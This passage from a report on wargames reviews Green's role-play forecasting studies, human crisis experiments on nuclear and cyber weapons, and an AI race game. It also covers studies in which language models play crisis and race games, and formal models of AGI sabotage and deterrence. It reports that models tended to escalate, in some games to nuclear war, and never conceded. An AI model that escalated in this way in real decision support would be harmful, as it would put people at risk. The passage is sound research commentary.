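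Garry Brewer also thought that the standard of proof should depend on what a game is for. He pointed out in *Gaming* (1974) that people judge a game for teaching students less harshly than one for testing a theory. He placed the methods on a spectrum from formal models to free-form games, with computer simulations and games that combine people with computers in between. Formal models contain few variables but are clear and easy to manipulate. Free-form games are the hardest to control and the most likely to produce new insights. He listed advocacy among their actual uses, and this use gives some sponsors a reason to encourage the misreading that Levine feared.

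Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND researcher, divided games more finely in *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), into those that explore a system, compare conditions, seek new options or evaluate plans. Some of the Cold War and AI games fit her categories roughly as follows.

| Purpose | Example | What the result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a system | Robot Insurgency | A list of the actors, connections and gaps that informed people think matter | How likely the crisis is |
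| Compare conditions | Kwa's sessions with a cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing | That a change in the situation changes what players do, after enough runs | Whether real governments would change in the same way |
| Seek new options | The American team in RAND's fourth Cold War round, free to try any strategy | That an option exists and someone can argue for it | Whether it would work |
| Evaluate a plan | SIGMA I-64, on bombing North Vietnam | That the plan has a particular weakness | Whether a plan that survives the game is sound |

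Organisers sometimes run one kind of game but report a result that only another kind could support. Intelligence Rising began as an exploration of possible futures and became mainly a teaching game. Its facilitators say that pausing development frequently led to better outcomes, but to make that comparison they would have needed similar groups that differed only in whether they could pause. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* similarly advises sponsors that a broad question is likely to produce topics for later analysis, while a focused one is likely to produce a more specific hypothesis.

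A game can also test a formal model. Bartels's *Adding Shots on Target* (2017) mentions a RAND team that used a manual game to check a game-theoretic model of conflict in space. If players keep finding a profitable move that the model leaves out, the analyst has to add it or explain why real governments would not make it.

People who run games usually deny that games can predict outcomes. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, writes that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game produces understanding. Yet researchers have directly compared role-playing with game theory only on prediction, and role-playing did rather well.

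### Green's comparison

When New Zealand split up its state electricity company in 1999, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the new generating companies. The executives acted so differently from how they expected the market to behave that the company ignored the result and then tried game theory. One of its managers later said that game theory had been no help and that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened.

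Kesten Green, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, set out to discover whether this was more than a good anecdote. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting the decisions in six real conflicts:

- **Artists' Protest.** Artists demanded financial support from their government, which gave in.
- **Distribution Channel.** The Philco Corporation proposed a commercial partnership, and the parties made a long-term commitment.
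- **55% Pay Plan.** American football players and team owners disagreed over shares of revenue. The players went on a long strike.
- **Zenith Investment.** The managers of British Steel, under a disguised name, had to decide whether to buy new steel plants. They bought two.
- **Panalba Drug Policy.** The board of the drug company Upjohn had to choose a policy on a product when its own interests conflicted with those of the people taking it. It put its own interests first.
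- **Nurses Dispute.** Nurses went on strike because their employer had offered them a much smaller rise than it had given to intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. The two sides eventually agreed on a settlement.

The forecasters read a short description of each conflict and chose from a list of possible decisions. A forecast counted as correct only if it matched what the parties had done. Each list had three to six entries, so choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time on average.

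The first group was 290 people with no special knowledge, who used their unaided judgement, and the second was 21 game theorists. Green had written to 558 addresses, mostly of Game Theory Society members, and 72 of those who declined said they were too busy. The 21 who took part had a median of about six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

The third group was 933 people, mostly university students, who acted out the conflicts. Each player read a description of one role, adopted it, and only then read about the conflict. The players then met the others in their small group, bargained until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and wrote down the result. In the Zenith and Nurses role-plays this usually took half an hour to an hour. Each small group's decision counted as one forecast.

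Many of the forecasts from the first and third groups came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, who is not the Armstrong of *Racing to the Precipice*. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Role-players | Game theorists | Unaided judgement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
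| Artists' Protest | 29 (14) | 6 (18) | 5 (39) | 17 |
| Distribution Channel | 75 (12) | 31 (13) | 5 (42) | 33 |
| 55% Pay Plan | 60 (10) | 29 (17) | 27 (15) | 25 |
| Zenith Investment | 59 (17) | 22 (18) | 29 (21) | 33 |
| Panalba Drug Policy | 76 (83) | 84 (19) | 34 (68) | 20 |
| Nurses Dispute | 82 (22) | 50 (14) | 68 (22) | 33 |
| **Average of the six** | **64 (158)** | **37 (99)** | **28 (207)** | **27** |

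The game theorists' small advantage over unaided judgement comes almost entirely from the Panalba conflict. Without it, they average 28% accuracy, the unaided judges 27% and chance 28%, while the role-players still reach 61%. In the Panalba role-play, only the company's board took part and nobody represented the customers, whereas the other five conflicts all involved parties dealing with each other.

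A forecast can be useful without being exactly right, so Green also scored each set of forecasts by what it would have led a manager to expect. A set earned 2 points if most of its forecasts were correct and lost 2 if most were badly wrong, with smaller scores in between. In total, the game theorists earned 2 points out of a possible 12, and the role-players earned 10.5. In the Artists' Protest, only 4 of the 14 role-plays matched the government's decision, but another 9 came close to it.

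This scoring also shows the value of repetition. A single role-play was right a little under two-thirds of the time on average, but the majority result was right in five out of six conflicts. Organisers who run an AI game scenario only once can expect, at best, the accuracy of a single role-play.

The results count against part of Levine's complaint about ersatz people. Students who had never run a steel company or led a strike forecast those conflicts better than the game theorists did. In eight of the Zenith groups, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people good with numbers. Five of the eight were correct, compared with five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. There were too few groups to rule out a modest benefit from careful casting, and Pauly's comparison of students with officials suggests that casting can matter a great deal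 when the decision is more extreme than a pay settlement.

### Objections and further tests

Six conflicts is a small sample. Armstrong points out in a commentary on the study that more than 1,100 people took part, but more participants only make the figure for each conflict more precise. The role-players beat the game theorists in five of the six conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, a method picked in advance would win at least five about 11% of the time.

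Some participants might also have recognised the cases. Green asked them whether they had, and left out the one game theorist who recognised the Artists' Protest. A student in one Zenith group also knew the case, but did not remember the decision or discuss the case with the others. Information may also have been unequal, because not all of the unaided judges in Armstrong's experiments received descriptions of the roles. Earlier work by Armstrong and a colleague had found that these descriptions did not affect judges' accuracy.

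The most serious doubt concerns Green's definition of game theory as whatever game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem. Respondents did not have to write down payoffs or solve for an equilibrium, and some of their answers suggested that they had not. Six of those who declined to take part said that game theory was inappropriate for these conflicts. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual real conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

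Green tried to check this by having five economics students rate how far each answer reflected a knowledge of game theory. Forecasts with higher ratings were correct 48% of the time and the others 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More experience and more time on the problem did not improve the forecasts either. Green also argued that if game theorists chose not to use their theory, they must have thought it unhelpful or too much trouble. This answer is reasonable for a manager deciding whom to hire, but weaker for a reader deciding how far to trust *Racing to the Precipice*, which took much longer than 40 minutes to produce and does not forecast any particular decision.

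Armstrong's *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* argues that biases in the design favoured the game theorists, so their gain over unaided judgement may not be real and role-playing's advantage is probably larger than Green found. The game theorists could take as long as they liked and decline the conflicts they found hardest. But Armstrong had supplied much of the data and recommended role-playing for years, so his opinion is not independent. Green (2002) replied to all the published commentaries in *Embroiled in a conflict*, arguing that none of their concerns threatened his conclusion.

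Green (2004) gave a better reply by collecting more data. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* reports results for eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. This time 23 game theorists were correct in 31% of 102 forecasts, students using their own judgement in 32% of 357, and role-players in 62% of 105. The published version, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), was meant to test whether the first study had put the game theorists at a disadvantage, but the new conflicts did not help them. In other work, Green found that experts forecasting without a formal method were also right only about a third of the time. Forecasters who listed similar past conflicts and used them as a guide were right 45% of the time.

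Imagining the other side's point of view without acting it out helped very little, so it probably doesn't explain why the role-players did well. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to think through how each party to a conflict would see the situation. Students were right 33% of the time and a more expert group 31%, when chance was 28%. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

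An older experiment by Babcock and colleagues suggests part of the reason. They told half the participants that they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute and the other half that they would represent the defendant, then gave everyone the same material about the case. Each half read the facts in ways that suited its own side, and the two halves disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. Real parties to a dispute have the same bias. Two biased players find out how stubborn it makes people when they meet, while a neutral judge, who doesn't share the bias, may find this hard to guess.

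### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Green's role-plays resemble the easiest part of what AI games attempt. Each involved a few parties and a single decision, and usually took less than an hour. Armstrong (2001) reviewed the earlier evidence, in which role-playing was correct for 56% of 143 predictions and unaided experts for 16% of 172. He concluded that the method works best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. Cold War crises suited games for much the same reason. They had two main adversaries, developed quickly, and were serious enough for the highest officials to take charge. An AI race involves several companies and governments and lasts for years, and people well below the president make many of the important decisions.

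The number of moves matters most. Suppose an AI race depends on five decisions in a row, and a role-play forecasts each one with the 62% accuracy of Green's role-plays. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is about 9%. With the game theorists' 31% accuracy, it is 0.3%. Role-playing would still be much the better method, but it would very likely get at least one of the five decisions wrong.

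The written descriptions gave Green's study a hidden advantage that no AI game can have, because whoever writes about a finished dispute knows which facts turned out to matter. Green's Zenith description came from a television documentary about the decision, and one of the nurses' negotiators thought the account of that dispute fair and accurate. All three methods used the same descriptions, so this does not explain why role-playing did better, but it probably made all of them more accurate than they would be on an unfinished conflict. The designer of an AI game has to guess now whether the important fact in 2029 will be chip supply, a stolen system or a quarrel inside one company. The designer also cannot be sure, as Green could, that the list of possible decisions includes the real outcome.

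The roles for an AI race are also hard to write. Everyone agrees that nurses on strike want higher pay, but specialists disagree about whether China's leaders want to reach AGI first, to avoid falling far behind, or mainly to stay in control at home, and nobody knows what an advanced AI would want. A writer who specifies these aims in a role sheet has already made a large part of the forecast. If Green is right, players can work out what follows from the aims more accurately than an analyst can, but they cannot correct the aims themselves.

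His results suggest where each method might do better. Gintis has argued that people behave much as the theory of self-interest predicts in anonymous markets, but quite differently when they deal with each other directly. The game theorists' one success, Panalba, fits this, because the board never had to face its customers. Companies that set their pace of development without negotiating are somewhat closer to that case, so a formal model may describe them fairly well. Talks between Washington and Beijing about inspections are closer to the nurses' dispute. But one conflict out of six is very little evidence for this division, and the leading AI companies watch each other far more closely than firms in an anonymous market do.

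One answer to Levine's worry about plausible stories is to use games to identify possibilities and then ask forecasters how likely each one is. Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026) summarises a recent paper that recommends combining the two methods in American defence organisations. Organisers could also copy Green more directly by having groups role-play smaller disputes along the way, such as a company's quarrel with a government over how the government may use its system. These disputes have two sides and often end within months, so the organisers could record the groups' forecasts beforehand and later count how many were right.

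## Games repeated as controlled experiments, with people and with language models

If a single crisis game ends in war, nobody can tell whether the scenario, the umpire or one stubborn player caused it. An experiment separates these causes by giving many groups the same crisis and changing one feature of it for some of them, chosen at random. Both sets of groups then have roughly equal numbers of stubborn players, so if the two sets behave differently, the changed feature is the likely cause. Kwa's two sessions were too few for this method to work.

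### The International Crisis Wargame

Many scholars feared that a government would launch its nuclear weapons early if it thought an enemy could hack the computers that control them. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this by running the same game with 580 people in 115 teams. The teams played at the US Naval War College, at several universities, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online.

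Each team of four to six people plays the cabinet of an invented country, Our State. An equally powerful neighbour, Other State, has stirred up a revolt in a border region and seized the region. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The team writes a plan and chooses from a list of sixteen actions. It then does the same for a second, worse scenario, in which Other State has invaded and is considering using nuclear weapons first. Both scenarios together take about three hours.

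The organisers also gave each team two sheets of paper with randomly assigned contents. Each team learned from one sheet whether it had a cyber weapon that could stop Other State from launching its nuclear missiles, and from the other whether Other State had the same weapon against it. This produced four kinds of team. Both weapons were described in nearly identical words: the weapon would probably work, but nobody knew for how long.

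| What the team learned | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Used the cyber weapon (second scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the weapon, and Other State does not | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both have the weapon | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only Other State has the weapon | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither has the weapon | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second. Every team that used them had the cyber weapon itself. If fear of being hacked had led to early launches, the teams in the third row should have been the most likely to launch.

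If the four groups were about the same size, each had roughly 29 teams, and a gap as large as the one between 41% and 28% on alert would appear by chance about three times in ten. The result on nuclear use is more reliable, although it depends on only nine or ten teams. If half of all teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all nine or ten had it is at most about 1 in 500.

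The players' written plans and survey answers help explain the numbers. On teams that Other State could hack but that had no cyber weapon themselves, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought this vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own missiles would launch. Players with the cyber weapon mostly used it to try to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces, and many combined it with air strikes or special forces. They also trusted it more than the briefing justified. In the second scenario, over 30% of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans.

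The written plans also showed a danger that does not appear in the counts of nuclear use. Many teams that Other State could hack wanted to let lower-ranking commanders launch, or to automate the decision. One team told its commanders to respond to a successful cyberattack on the command system as if it were a nuclear attack. That team would count as restrained in the table, even though its order meant that a computer fault could have started a war.

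### SIGNAL, a nuclear game played online

In the International Crisis Wargame, nobody plays Other State. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used SIGNAL, a game with live opponents. Three people compete online on a map of hexagons, each running an invented country. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, players score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. In each round, they first place tokens and face-down cards that hint at what they may do, then take turns carrying out some of those actions. The rules determine every result, so the game needs no umpire.

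Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. A large weapon in SIGNAL permanently destroys six hexagons, and a small one destroys one. In 209 games the two nuclear countries had only large weapons. In another 216 they also had small ones and weapons that disable electronics.

The paper's statistical estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games with or without the small weapons. Even with 425 games, though, the results are compatible with small weapons lowering that rate to about 64% or raising it to about 81%. Reddie and Goldblum also checked whether people were launching in the fifth and final round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Without that round, the figures are about 61% with large weapons only and 66% with both kinds, a difference that could still be due to chance.

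Reddie and Goldblum then put similar crises to 208 people in a survey, where the small weapons seemed to matter a lot. About 33% of respondents recommended nuclear use when only large weapons were available, and about 64% did when there were small ones too. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked. Counting only each person's first choice reduced the figures to about 9% and 15%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A survey respondent can add a nuclear strike to a list without giving anything up, whereas a SIGNAL player has to buy the card and may then face a nuclear reply. Someone who had run only the survey would have concluded that small nuclear weapons are dangerous, although the game alone might have led them to think the weapons hardly matter.

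### What control costs

Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games with only large weapons, but in 9% of second scenarios in the International Crisis Wargame. RAND's two Cold War games differed in the same direction, with nuclear wars only in the one with fixed rules. The newer games also differ in too many ways to tell why. SIGNAL's players acted alone, for points, on an abstract map. Players in the International Crisis Wargame worked in teams and had to persuade their teammates, and one reported being overruled and "impeached" by colleagues for wanting to use nuclear weapons. An experiment can measure precisely how a single change affects one game, but the design of the game affects the result much more.

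To make their teams comparable, Schneider and colleagues allowed each team only one move per scenario and began the second scenario the same way whatever the team had done in the first. As a result, a team that tried to disable Other State's missiles never found out whether it had worked. The researchers had worried that players with one move would ignore later consequences, but many plans included instructions for what to do if Other State responded in a certain way, and some teams saved their cyber weapon for later.

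The researchers invented the countries so that officials could play without revealing secrets and nobody would simply re-enact a familiar dispute. This only partly worked, as 59% of players said they had thought of a real country. But they named many different ones, from North Korea to Venezuela.

An experiment also needs more players than there are senior officials. More than half of the players in the International Crisis Wargame had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16% considered themselves experts on nuclear weapons. SIGNAL's players came from a university laboratory and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Reddie and Goldblum found negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had national security experience or knowledge of nuclear issues. This suggests that ordinary specialists play much as other people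 do, but the finding may not extend to officials like those in Pauly's Cold War games, whom few of these players resemble. In slides for a 2024 course at ISODARCO, a school on disarmament, Reddie still listed who gets to play and whether to use real countries among the choices a designer has to make.

### An AI race as an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited about 340 people online to play an AI race game. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, both companies simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points per round than Safe, whatever the rival chose. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted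 nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two companies split if they were tied.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair's experimental group.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same earns 1 point a round and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 unless a setback occurs. With a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is 90% × 1/9, or 10%, so the player's expected total is about 99. Choosing Unsafe every time would bring only about 12 on average. Even at the highest risk, a player facing a rival who always chooses Safe can therefore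 expect to earn more by choosing Unsafe once than by never choosing it.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who dislike risk would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers also found two patterns that they had not planned to test for, so these findings are more tentative. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so, and players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose it. A player's earlier moves also affect the rival's, so the data cannot show that the rival's last move caused the response.

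The rules may explain part of the effect of falling behind. Only the winner, or players who tie, can suffer a setback. A player who has stopped trying to catch up can therefore collect the extra points from Unsafe without risk, and need not fear losing to do so. In a real race, a laboratory in second place could still cause an accident.

### Language models as players

A language model is an AI system trained on text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can play any game that a researcher can describe in words. The researcher sends it the situation, it replies with a move, and a program works out the result and sends back the next situation. Hundreds of runs cost little and do not require anyone to give up an afternoon.

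Two early studies gave reasons for caution. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. When a language model wrote out the team's discussion, the imaginary players barely responded to each other. Giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the effect these had on real players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models in simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate.

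Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tried a longer game with newer systems. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, the model playing each leader assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and secretly chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and it told only the side responsible that the action was unintended.

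Each language model took 14 seats across the games, counting both sides when it played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model reached a given level.

| Language model | Tactical nuclear weapons or beyond | Threat of all-out nuclear attack or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

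Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, though it had already chosen an extreme action each time. No language model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be just a threat, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its seats in open-ended games and in all of its seats in games with a fixed last turn. Against the other two language models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. These are small samples, and the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

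Payne says the three models have distinct personalities, with Gemini as the "madman" who uses unpredictability as a weapon. Some of this was already in Payne's briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader against a copy of itself, it too wrote about using a reputation for unpredictability to keep its opponent uncertain.

These rates of nuclear use are far higher than those in the International Crisis Wargame, but the games differed in their rules as well as their players. Payne's games had a winner, an opponent who fought back and up to 40 turns to escalate. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons more often under those rules.

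### The same AI race, with people and language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* makes a fairer comparison because its language models play the same two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han gave to people. The table shows how often people and each language model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The figure for each model comes from 60 plays.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
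| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three versions of Gemini | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at a rate only two points from people's, but it may not be a good substitute for them in research, because it arrived at that rate differently. A statistical program was trained to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the information the program relied on to predict people's choices, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, with a figure of 51%, but chose Unsafe less than half as often.

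The language models' play also varied much less than people's. The researchers sorted all the plays into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. Opus chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people often chose it even at 90%.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on the language models' choices. Depending on the model, they chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that their company's executive loved risk than when told the executive avoided it. Among people, a measured taste for risk had almost no relationship with how they played. In another test, the researchers kept the rules the same but changed the story around them and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Changing the story shifted the rate of Unsafe choices by as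 much as 34 percentage points when P stood for Safe, but made no difference when Q did.

That last result came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that did not follow the game very well. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Larger models may do better, but the example shows why researchers should test comprehension first, since a player can produce an orderly record of moves without understanding the state of the race.

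### Why many consistent runs can mislead

More runs reduce the error due to chance, but they don't bring a language model's decisions any closer to those of real leaders. Running a model a thousand times is more like asking one person the same question a thousand times than asking a thousand people. Suppose that real leaders would race in 30% of crises of a certain kind, and that a language model races in 70% of them. After 1,000 runs, a researcher would estimate the model's rate at 70%, give or take 3 points. Twenty groups of experienced officials would give a much rougher estimate, perhaps 30% give or take 20 points, but it would be centred on the real leaders' rate.

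Claude Opus 5's response to risk is a reason not to rely on a language model to show the effect of changing the scenario, even if errors in its overall rate of racing are set aside. An analyst who used the model to plan safety rules would conclude that a higher risk of losing everything almost stops unsafe development, but the experiment with people gives little support for that.

The results also go out of date quickly. Payne published in February 2026, and by August *Humans Are More Diverse* included Claude Sonnet 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. A new version may play differently for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as a change in how its developer trains it to be helpful. Human players' habits also change, but not all at once.

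Researchers can check a language model against people only where they have data on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews such checks, including one that compared language models' answers with those of 3,200 people from 16 identity groups. For decisions about AI races, the available comparisons involve online volunteers and some national security experts. Nobody has data on heads of government facing a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have not been able to test language models against the players who matter most.

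### Searching scenarios before people play

Defenders of the method can accept nearly all of this criticism. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that language models behave like human leaders or states. It argues that they are useful because researchers can vary features such as the number of rivals or how long the players expect to compete, and can read the private reasoning behind every move. According to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), enthusiasts stress cost and scale, while sceptics doubt that a language model can stand in for a person at all. The paper argues that researchers should use such simulations only where they can justify them. *Humans Are More Diverse* cites a similar view, that simulations suit pilot studies and exploration until researchers have validated them against the relevant people.

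A game designer could use them in this way to choose a scenario. Suppose an AI crisis has five features that might matter, such as whether the rival's progress is secret, and each has two settings, which makes 32 versions. Testing each version 20 times takes 640 games. If each game took five people three hours, the games would take 9,600 hours of people's time, several times what RAND's 52 runs of its AGI scenarios used. Language models could play all 640 games, and the designer could then give the two or three most interesting versions to people.

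Language models could also help find faults in the rules. A few hundred trial runs of Fernández Domingos and Han's race might have shown that a trailing player loses nothing by choosing Unsafe, early enough to change the rule before 340 people played. A rule that rewards an odd strategy does so whoever is playing, so a model can expose the fault even if it doesn't think like a person.

A language model may be a more natural choice than a person to play the AI in exercises such as the AI Futures Project's. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI for decision support. Anyone deciding whether to take a language model's advice in a crisis needs to know how that model tends to behave, and repeated games are a reasonable way to measure this.

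The main risk of searching this way is discarding a scenario in which only people would have done something interesting. Payne's language models never made a concession, so a designer who relied on them might remove concessions from the list of moves. But in the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, most human teams looked for a diplomatic way back to the status quo. The designer could partly guard against this risk by also having people play a few randomly chosen versions that the search rejected.

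## Where games, formal models and events agree and differ

Anyone who designs a game or formal model of an AI race has to decide who the players are, how the race can end, and how a loser can respond. The table compares the usual answers.

| Assumption | Most formal models | The AI games | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the pace | Only countries, or only companies | Companies set it, and governments try to steer them | The games add a second kind of player |
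| How many can win | One | Often several | They disagree, but long turns explain many of the ties |
| What rivals believe | Both see the same dangers and rewards | Even advisers to one government disagree | They disagree |
| What the loser does | Accepts second place, except in models of sabotage | Often steals or attacks | The games support the models of sabotage |
| Whether agreements hold | They can, if cheating is visible and enough time remains | Usually at least one party cheats | They largely agree on the conditions |

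### Who decides, and who can win

In the Abraham game, each country sets the pace and its companies follow. Fudenberg and Koh leave governments out and study two firms. Intelligence Rising includes both governments and companies, and their relationship changes during play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that American governments often formed late partnerships with AI companies. The company usually kept the final decision about deploying transformative AI while the state stood ready to defend it by force, so a government could end up fighting a war over a race it did not control.

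A model with one player per country also hides conflicts of interest between a government and its companies. In the earlier example of the Abraham game, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 1.2. If the shared danger means a loss of 2 for each country, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a company that received the whole gain and bore only a quarter of the loss would gain 1.2 and lose 0.5, so it would accelerate even though its government would prefer that it didn't.

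The games give modelers some justification for including only a few players. In the early free-form version of Intelligence Rising, the organisers tried adding other teams. Teams that neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. This evidence is fairly weak, because the facilitator decided what these teams' moves achieved.

Formal models often assume that a race has a single winner, but they don't have to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and both firms keep earning until a disaster ends the game. Whether a real race would have one winner depends mostly on whether a small lead in AI can become permanent, which is a question about technology that players cannot answer by playing a wargame.

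### What rivals believe about each other

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad losing control would have to be for a state to do better by pausing. But a state needs its own estimate of that harm to compare with the threshold. In RAND's Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that advisers to the same president disagreed about both the danger and the first-mover advantage.

Disagreement between countries can be just as important. Suppose Washington puts the shared cost in the Abraham game at 2, and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does, because 1.2 is more than 1. If Washington assumes that Beijing shares its fears, it may hold back and get 3.8 instead of the 5 it would have got by accelerating. Washington therefore needs to know what Beijing believes as well as how dangerous AGI is. RAND's one-sided exercises can show how Americans guess at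 Beijing's beliefs, but not whether those guesses are correct.

### Why agreements fail

Treaties in Intelligence Rising broke down under roughly the conditions in which the formal model by Abraham and colleagues predicts that cooperation will fail. In that model, the threat of retaliation fails when AGI will probably arrive before the retaliation does. Players in Intelligence Rising often negotiated only at the end, so their broken treaties do not contradict the models in which cooperation is stable.

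The games also suggest that restraint can fail without anyone cheating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw some governments act firmly on AI safety early and then turn to other goals. Formal models rarely include governments' limited attention. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a system that is ahead of safety research remains dangerous even while its developer pauses, so a government that loses interest after announcing a pause may leave much of the danger in place.

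### Sabotage by the side that is behind

Wargames and formal models agree most closely about attacks on the leader. Root derives mutual sabotage as an equilibrium, and in quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked the leader. But analysts disagree about whether the possibility of sabotage makes a race more or less likely to begin.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using sabotage as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country would hold back because its rival could disable its AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe attacks, from hacking and corrupting an AI system to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a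 precedent. For the arrangement to be stable, each side would need to see what the other was building and be able to sabotage it.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a related conclusion by changing the payoffs. If rivals can steal an AI system or sabotage the project, the leader may lose much of what it raced for. In the paper's payoff table, a country that races alone gets 3, the same as if neither country raced, so it gains nothing by starting a race.

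A RAND researcher's essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry.

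*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows what a credible threat would change. The paper compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a fixed loss. If π is 0.5 and I is 1, raising D from 100 to 200 raises the required prize from 102 to 202. In the paper's AGI race, D cancels out, so raising it has no effect. Unlike a shared catastrophe, sabotage could punish only the country that races, so a believable threat of sabotage could restore the deterrent that the AGI race lacks.

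The games offer some evidence against the deterrence theory. Teams in Intelligence Rising kept building transformative AI although their rivals could attack them, and some rivals did. The facilitators also thought that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up military power, perhaps because players could do it in secret. A secret weapon is a poor deterrent because rivals do not know about it. But the facilitators did not count how many teams were attacked or how many quietly gave up racing because they feared sabotage, and the second group would have been harder to notice.

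### When agreement between games is independent support

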